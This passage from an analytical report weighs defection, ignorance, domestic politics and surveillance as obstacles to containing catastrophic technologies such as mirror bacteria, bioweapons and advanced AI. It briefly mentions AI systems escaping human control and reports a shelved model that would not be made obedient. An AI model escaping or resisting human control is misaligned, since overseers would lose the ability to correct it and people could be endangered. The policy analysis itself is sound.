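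That makes restraint easier with mirror life than with AI, where a system can be profitable long before it is dangerous. Kalra and colleagues expect that anyone who pursues mirror life anyway will reject the warning, think they can control the risk, or believe it could be a controllable weapon. If the warning is right, all of these people are mistaken and evidence might stop them, but it would not stop someone who wants an organism that nobody can control.

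### People who want the harm

A malicious actor may succeed even if almost everyone else cooperates. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and could not be deterred. One in a million of the world's 8 billion people is 8,000. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the skills and equipment that a weapon requires. If malice and ability are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.8, and there is a 55 per cent chance that at least one exists. If the weapon becomes easier, so that one person in 1,000 has the ability, the expected number is 8 and it is almost certain that someone has both.

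Punishment doesn't do much to deter people who are willing to die, even if the police would catch every one of them. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because we don't know, even to within several powers of ten, how many attackers a future weapon would require. Halving the number helps only if it leaves fewer attackers than the weapon requires, so if one is enough, it doesn't help while any remain.

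The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo shows that lack of ability can protect us when deterrence doesn't. It sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, but it used a harmless vaccine strain and apparently made nobody ill. Two years later it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Technical difficulty limited what the sect could do, but it protects us less as biology gets easier. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes growing concern that more capable and accessible AI will make it easier to misuse biology.

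One response is to control access. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. Laboratories could also screen their staff more carefully, which would help most in the first years of a new technique, when few people know how to use it. The United States adopted rules in 2024 that required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that a presidential order in May 2025 called for revising or replacing these rules.

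Cooperation still matters among the suppliers who act as gatekeepers. Screening costs money, so a supplier that skips it can charge less. An attacker needs to find only one such supplier, which makes screening a weakest-link good. Liability and trade restrictions can work because the supplier responds to financial incentives, even if its customer is a terrorist.

Restricting access to the ingredients doesn't work once they are widely available. The police would then have to intercept attackers before they act. Bostrom thinks this could require constant surveillance of everyone, which would create dangers of its own.

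Sharing evidence of a danger can also dissuade people who have misjudged it while helping malicious actors. Szilard could not persuade physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions without telling them why, and each explanation spread the dangerous idea further. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria also had to tell everyone what they feared, which they could do fairly safely because nobody can build them yet. But a warning about a weapon that is easy to make could show malicious actors how to make it.

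Defences such as vaccines and early detection work whatever the attacker's motives, and they protect against accidents too. But Kalra and colleagues give them only a limited role against mirror life, because containment may become impossible as soon as the first organism exists.

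## Would cooperation be enough?

Premise 4 is that the danger would be manageable if everyone held back, and premise 5 is that no other obstacle matters as much as defection. Both could be false even if every race is a prisoner's dilemma. People may not know how to make a technology safe, or may disagree about whether it is dangerous. Groups inside a country may block measures that would benefit the whole country. A system strong enough to make everyone cooperate could become the worst danger.

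### When nobody knows how to be safe

Chemists introduced CFCs around 1930 to replace the poisonous and flammable gases in early refrigerators. Nobody realized that CFCs could destroy ozone until 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the chemistry. For more than forty years, perfect cooperation between states would have done nothing to protect the ozone layer. Free-riding became an obstacle only after scientists discovered the danger and governments had something to cooperate on.

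Some researchers see a danger in advanced AI but no remedy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* summarizes their argument: if people create an intelligence far greater than their own before learning to control it, humans could go extinct. This argument applies no matter who creates it. A single laboratory run by all the world's governments would have no rivals, but it could still lose control of what it built.

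In the racing models by Armstrong and by Roussel and colleagues, full precautions make players completely safe, so this possibility does not arise. OpenAI may have faced a small version of the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved, because the model would not have been more obedient even if every competitor had promised restraint.

The physicist David Deutsch makes a much more general version of this diagnosis. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, and that people can solve any problem whose solution the laws of physics allow. He distrusts the policy of avoiding everything not yet shown to be safe, because a society that stops learning will be helpless against dangers it hasn't foreseen. In his view, the best protection is for open societies to learn faster than their enemies.

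Knowledge exposed the danger of CFCs and provided the substitutes, but Deutsch's principle doesn't guarantee that people will learn how to prevent a disaster before they learn how to cause one. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium dust, each grain protected by a thin coating. Ordinary fires go out in carbon dioxide, so fire is almost unknown there. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Anyone who understood this could set the deserts alight with a little oxygen and a strong spark, so the inhabitants are safe only as long as they know little chemistry. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations.

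The usual reply to the argument from ignorance is that cooperation buys time to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and want an international ban on developing superintelligence. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a ban that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe, and strong public support for it. If "holding back" in premise 4 means not building the technology at all, then ignorance of how to build it safely is no objection to the premise, because holding back doesn't require that knowledge. Dario Amodei asks for less than a ban. Kumari reports that his version of pacing would let training continue while giving companies time to improve their safeguards and outsiders time to test them.

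How much extra time helps depends on how hard the technology is to control. Suppose each year of research has a 5 per cent chance of producing a way to control it. If a race produces the technology in three years, the chance of finding the method in time is 14 per cent. Now suppose states agree to wait, but each year there is a 3 per cent chance that the agreement collapses and someone builds the technology at once. The chance of finding the method first rises to about 63 per cent. If the problem is ten times harder, with a 0.5 per cent chance of a solution each year, the agreement raises the chance of success almost tenfold, from 1.5 per cent to about 14 per cent, but the research would still probably fail to produce a method in time.

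Extra time is also less useful if researchers can't use it to learn how to control powerful systems. They may be able to learn this only by studying slightly less powerful ones. If so, an agreement that freezes development also slows their research. Pacing development avoids this, but companies then have to know how far they can safely go.

### When leaders doubt the danger

To defect is to press ahead in a way that harms the group. A leader who thinks the danger is small may not believe that pressing ahead harms anyone. He sees the game as deadlock, so assurances that his rival will hold back won't change his mind. If he is wrong, he is more like someone who has honestly misjudged the danger than like an opportunist.

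President Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 fit both diagnoses. In September he called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for claims about things that wouldn't happen, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he told the head of Nvidia that month that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI* reports that he told a rally on 14 October that the technology could become "too super" and that people had to keep an eye on it. In a CBS interview in November he said that the risks were manageable and that he didn't mind guardrails, but that he opposed any regulation that would leave the United States far behind China. He also said that China would have the technology if America didn't.

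Trump has expressed both the view that the danger is a hoax and a fear of coming second to China. The two are compatible, since a small risk may be worth taking to avoid a large defeat. Someone who fears coming second might hold back if China did, but someone who thinks the danger is a hoax would have no reason to hold back even then.

Chinese officials talk more about control. Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Wang Yi wants China and the United States to keep AI under human control and discuss rules that could apply worldwide. But China also calls its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), and it dismissed the call for pacing as a delaying tactic.

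The two governments announced that dialogue in almost identical sentences, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Neither sentence commits its government to a view of how large the risks are. Before the talks in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports.

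Public statements are weak evidence of what governments believe about the danger, because a government has reason to call it small if it wants to race and large if it wants its rival to slow down.

Experts also disagree. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, mentioned earlier, about two thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so researchers might answer differently now.

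The American public seems more worried than its president. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent said that AI threatens humanity, and a 2025 poll in which 64 per cent said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The later poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for that policy. Roussel and colleagues say the Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates it, but people can believe AI is a threat without wanting to delay superintelligence.

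Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026), a column against slowing down, cites a Pew survey in which 40 per cent of Americans expected AI to hurt society. They may have been thinking of lost jobs rather than extinction. The column also reports that 67 per cent didn't trust the government to regulate AI, so many people may fear the technology without supporting government regulation, the usual way to restrain it.

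More evidence might not end the disagreement soon. Nielsen points out that there are no real experts on superintelligence, because nobody has built it, and that people judge it by intuitions from their own fields. For example, an economist thinks about labour markets and a security expert about new vulnerabilities. Persuading people that a technology is dangerous may also persuade them that it is worth having. Nielsen says early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several people who wanted power to start what became the leading AI companies.

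The race may itself cause some of the disagreement about danger. A government that would lose a lot by holding back has a motive to doubt that it needs to, and an agreement that reduced the loss would weaken that motive. Testing which obstacle matters more would require changing one thing at a time. If new evidence of danger makes a government hold back even though its rival races on, the obstacle was disagreement. If a reliable promise from the rival makes it hold back while its view of the danger stays the same, the obstacle was defection or the fear of it.

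Governments can also agree on what to do without agreeing on the risk. Suppose two governments promise to halt development if a particular test shows that AI systems can escape human control, and each would lose 20 from a halt. A government that sees a 1 per cent chance of that result expects to lose only 0.2 by promising, so it should sign in return for almost any concession. A government that sees a 40 per cent chance gets the protection it wants. This works only if the two can agree on a test and the warning comes before the disaster. The sceptical government must also keep its promise once the test requires a halt and it stands to lose the full 20, and at that point defection becomes the obstacle again.

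### Winners and losers at home

So far this report has treated each state as a single player, but a policy can be good for a country and bad for powerful people in it. Suppose a carbon tax would save a country 12 in climate damage and cost its coal industry 8. The country would gain 4 by acting alone, whatever other countries did. But the 12 is spread across millions of people who hardly notice their share, while coal companies and miners have strong reasons to fight the tax. If they block it, foreign governments may wrongly conclude that the country is free-riding.

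The political scientists Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argue that conflicts of this kind explain climate policy without free-riding. They examined statistics, archives and interviews with decision-makers, and found the evidence for free-riding weaker than the theory's influence would suggest. In their account, governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do or whether a treaty exists to deter free-riders.

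Several cases fit this account. Finland, Sweden and Norway were taxing carbon by 1991, before there was a climate treaty. The United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, and the European Union and Japan ratified it the following year anyway. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014, after its opponents won an election.

Voters don't seem to follow tit for tat either. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2013) surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little support for cutting fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same. There was more support for punishing polluters with economic sanctions, as Nordhaus's climate club would. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) ran three experiments in ten large emitters and found that pledges raised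 support abroad only when they were unconditional.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) reply in *Comment* that the tests in the 2020 article can't settle the matter. Those tests assume that a collective action problem would make countries reciprocate each other's policies and would prevent action where no treaty limits free-riding. Kennard and Schnakenberg point out that standard models imply neither.

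Two of the games described earlier show why. In the four-player public goods game with a return of 0.4, each player does best by contributing nothing, no matter what the others do, so a government that ignores other countries' policies is doing what the theory predicts. In Barrett's example for the FAO, ten states without a treaty make 40 units of effort each, because some effort is worthwhile for each state on its own. They are still free-riding, because 400 units each would be best for all of them.

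Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) held to their position in their rejoinder, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. Kennard and Schnakenberg's argument saves the theory from the 2020 tests, but it also makes the theory harder to confirm. If free-riding is compatible with both action and inaction, a lack of climate policy is not evidence that free-riding is the cause.

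A better test is to compare a country's effort with its own stake. Suppose a ton of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide, and a country bears 5 per cent of that. If it cared only about itself, it would price carbon at $10 a ton. The United States has a large stake but no national carbon price, so it seems to do less than even a free-rider should, though it has had other climate policies. Sweden would bear far less than 1 per cent of the damage, yet it taxes most heating and motor fuels at more than $100 a ton. Domestic politics explains both cases better than free-riding does. But free-riding does explain why very few countries do as much as would be best for the world.

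In these models, free-riding often also means that a country does less when others do more, because its own effort then adds less. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, finds the opposite pattern in an index of environmental policy that covers 40 countries from 1990 to 2020 and runs from 0 (lax) to 6 (strict). When the average for other countries was one point higher, a country's score the next year was about 0.9 points higher. Melnick thinks governments learn from each other, taking an ambitious policy abroad as a sign that green investment will pay.

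He treats these figures as correlations, not proof of a cause. Cheaper solar panels, for instance, could have led many countries to act at about the same time. He also distinguishes between doing less because others do more and doing less than would be best for everyone. His result is evidence against the first but does not show whether the second happens.

Domestic conflict affects AI policy too. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats nations as single rational actors, whereas an American governing party facing a presidential election every four years may put short-term gains ahead of the country's long-term interest. Townhall puts this year's spending on data centres at $700 billion, so many companies would lose from a slowdown. In November, just after Democrats won the midterm elections, Trump said he was ready to work with them on safeguards. If he follows through,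 voters will have changed American policy without any concession from China.

But international competition affects this domestic struggle. People who profit from rapid development can argue that restraint would help China, which is also Trump's argument against stricter rules. An agreement that verifiably restrained China would deprive them of that argument.

### The danger of too much cooperation

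Anyone able to stop every defector would have enormous power. In passages that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom concludes that two capacities together would protect the world against most black balls: policing that can intercept any person or small group preparing mass destruction, and global governance that can hold states to their agreements even when they have strong reasons to break them. To show how far the policing might go, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" and "freedom officers" monitor them.

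Bostrom argues that even people highly suspicious of surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the destruction of whole regions. He doesn't claim that the world should build such a system now, but waiting might lead to something harsher. In the "easy nukes" case, he expects governments would eventually resort to paid informants, frequent police raids and on-the-spot execution for possessing forbidden materials.

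A world government might be impossible to remove. Past tyrannies lost wars, fell behind freer countries, or ruled people who knew that life was better elsewhere. A world government would face no foreign rivals, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. The economist Bryan Caplan, who made this argument in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

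A small chance of permanent tyranny may be worse than a larger chance of devastation, in Bostrom's sense of the word, because the survivors of devastation could rebuild.

Nielsen shares the fear of surveillance and cites the Stasi, the East German secret police, but asks whether someone could design a system that protects liberty. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the median citizen, and that companies with such knowledge have done individuals much less harm than he would have expected in 2000. He proposes research on "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing at least the freedoms people have today. By "provably" he means very strong safeguards, since he doubts a mathematical proof is possible. Most existing surveillance systems lack outside oversight and competition, and he finds this encouraging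 because it leaves obvious improvements to try.

The comparison with Apple is weaker than it looks, because Apple can lose customers to other companies and lawsuits in independent courts. Nielsen himself thinks surveillance is naturally a monopoly, and a monopoly that covered the world would face no competitors and perhaps no independent courts.

Much cooperation doesn't require mass surveillance. Such surveillance is a response to malicious people who could act from home, and it isn't needed to restrain states that race each other. If a dangerous AI system can only be built in a huge data centre, inspectors can watch the data centres and leave everyone else alone. That would change if developers learned to build such systems on ordinary computers.

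Refusing to cooperate doesn't remove the danger of tyranny either. Kumari reports that Sam Altman sees two major risks from AI, loss of control and too much power in the hands of one person or company. If one state won the race completely, the result could be a world government that nobody else had agreed to. *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (Chitwood, 2026) reports Trump's statement that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, but a president's judgement is little protection if he is wrong or wants the power himself.

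In "My Techno-Optimism" (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that people can be safe without a strong central authority where defence is easy. He therefore wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as cleaner indoor air against pandemics and provably secure software. He calls this approach d/acc, where "d" can stand for defensive or decentralized and "acc" for acceleration. It is close to Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

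Nielsen objects that neither Buterin nor Bostrom explains how to make markets supply the protection. Much of this protection is a public good, so companies will provide too little. He suggests exploring a tax on the dangers of AI, like a carbon tax, but competing states would be tempted not to tax their own companies. Some defences avoid this problem, because a country that cleans the air in its buildings is safer whatever other countries do. But some weapons may have no defence, and Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may be one example. If such a weapon were also easy to make, the world would stay vulnerable permanently. Nielsen also worries that if every solution is technological, power will pass to the people who build the technology.

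### How the obstacles combine

The chance of success is *k* × *a*, where *k* is the chance that someone has found a safety measure that works and *a* is the chance that all the relevant actors adopt it. The examples below use invented values for both.

| *k* | *a* | Now | If defection ended | If ignorance ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 16% | 80% | 20% |

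The two worlds are almost equally dangerous, but ignorance is the main obstacle in one and defection in the other. Knowing only how often safety fails would not be enough to tell them apart.

The example's main fault is that it treats *k* and *a* as independent, when each obstacle affects the other. Cooperation gives researchers more time. Suppose that in the first row it doubles the time before anyone builds the technology, and that researchers are as likely to succeed in the second half of that time as in the first. Their chance of finding a method rises from 0.3 to 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. Ending defection then raises the chance of success to 51 per cent instead of 30, slightly more than ending ignorance would.

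Knowledge also affects cooperation. If researchers found a method cheap enough to raise *a* from 0.5 to 0.8, ending ignorance would bring the chance of success in the first row to 80 per cent. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups also cooperated far better when they knew the threshold for disaster. But partial knowledge can do harm. In Stafford and colleagues' model, making a technology somewhat safer can lead states to use it too soon. If a new measure raised *k* from 0.3 to 0.5 but led states to take enough extra risks to lower *a* from 0.5 to 0.25, the chance of success would drop from 15 to 12.5 per cent.

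The example also attributes every failure to adopt a measure to defection. Suppose *a* is 0.2 in the second row because the relevant leaders accept that the danger is real with probability 0.4 and, if they do, all hold back with probability 0.5. Ending defection would then raise the chance of success only to 32 per cent, because leaders who doubt the danger would still press ahead. Ending disagreement would raise it to 40 per cent, so disagreement would be the main obstacle. Separating out domestic opposition would change the numbers again. Which obstacle counts as the main one therefore depends partly on how finely we divide them.

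Ending defection may carry its own risk. If it required a world authority with a 20 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, and we counted tyranny as failure, the chance of success would fall from 30 to 24 per cent in the first row and from 80 to 64 per cent in the second. In the first row, a 50 per cent risk of tyranny would cancel the whole gain from ending defection.

In practice nobody can remove any of these obstacles completely, so the cost of reducing each one matters too. In the first row, suppose governments could spend $1 billion either on inspections, which would raise *a* by 0.1, or on research, which would raise *k* by 0.05. The inspections would raise the chance of success by 3 percentage points and the research by 2.5. Governments would therefore do more good by spending the money on reducing defection, even though ignorance would be the main obstacle.
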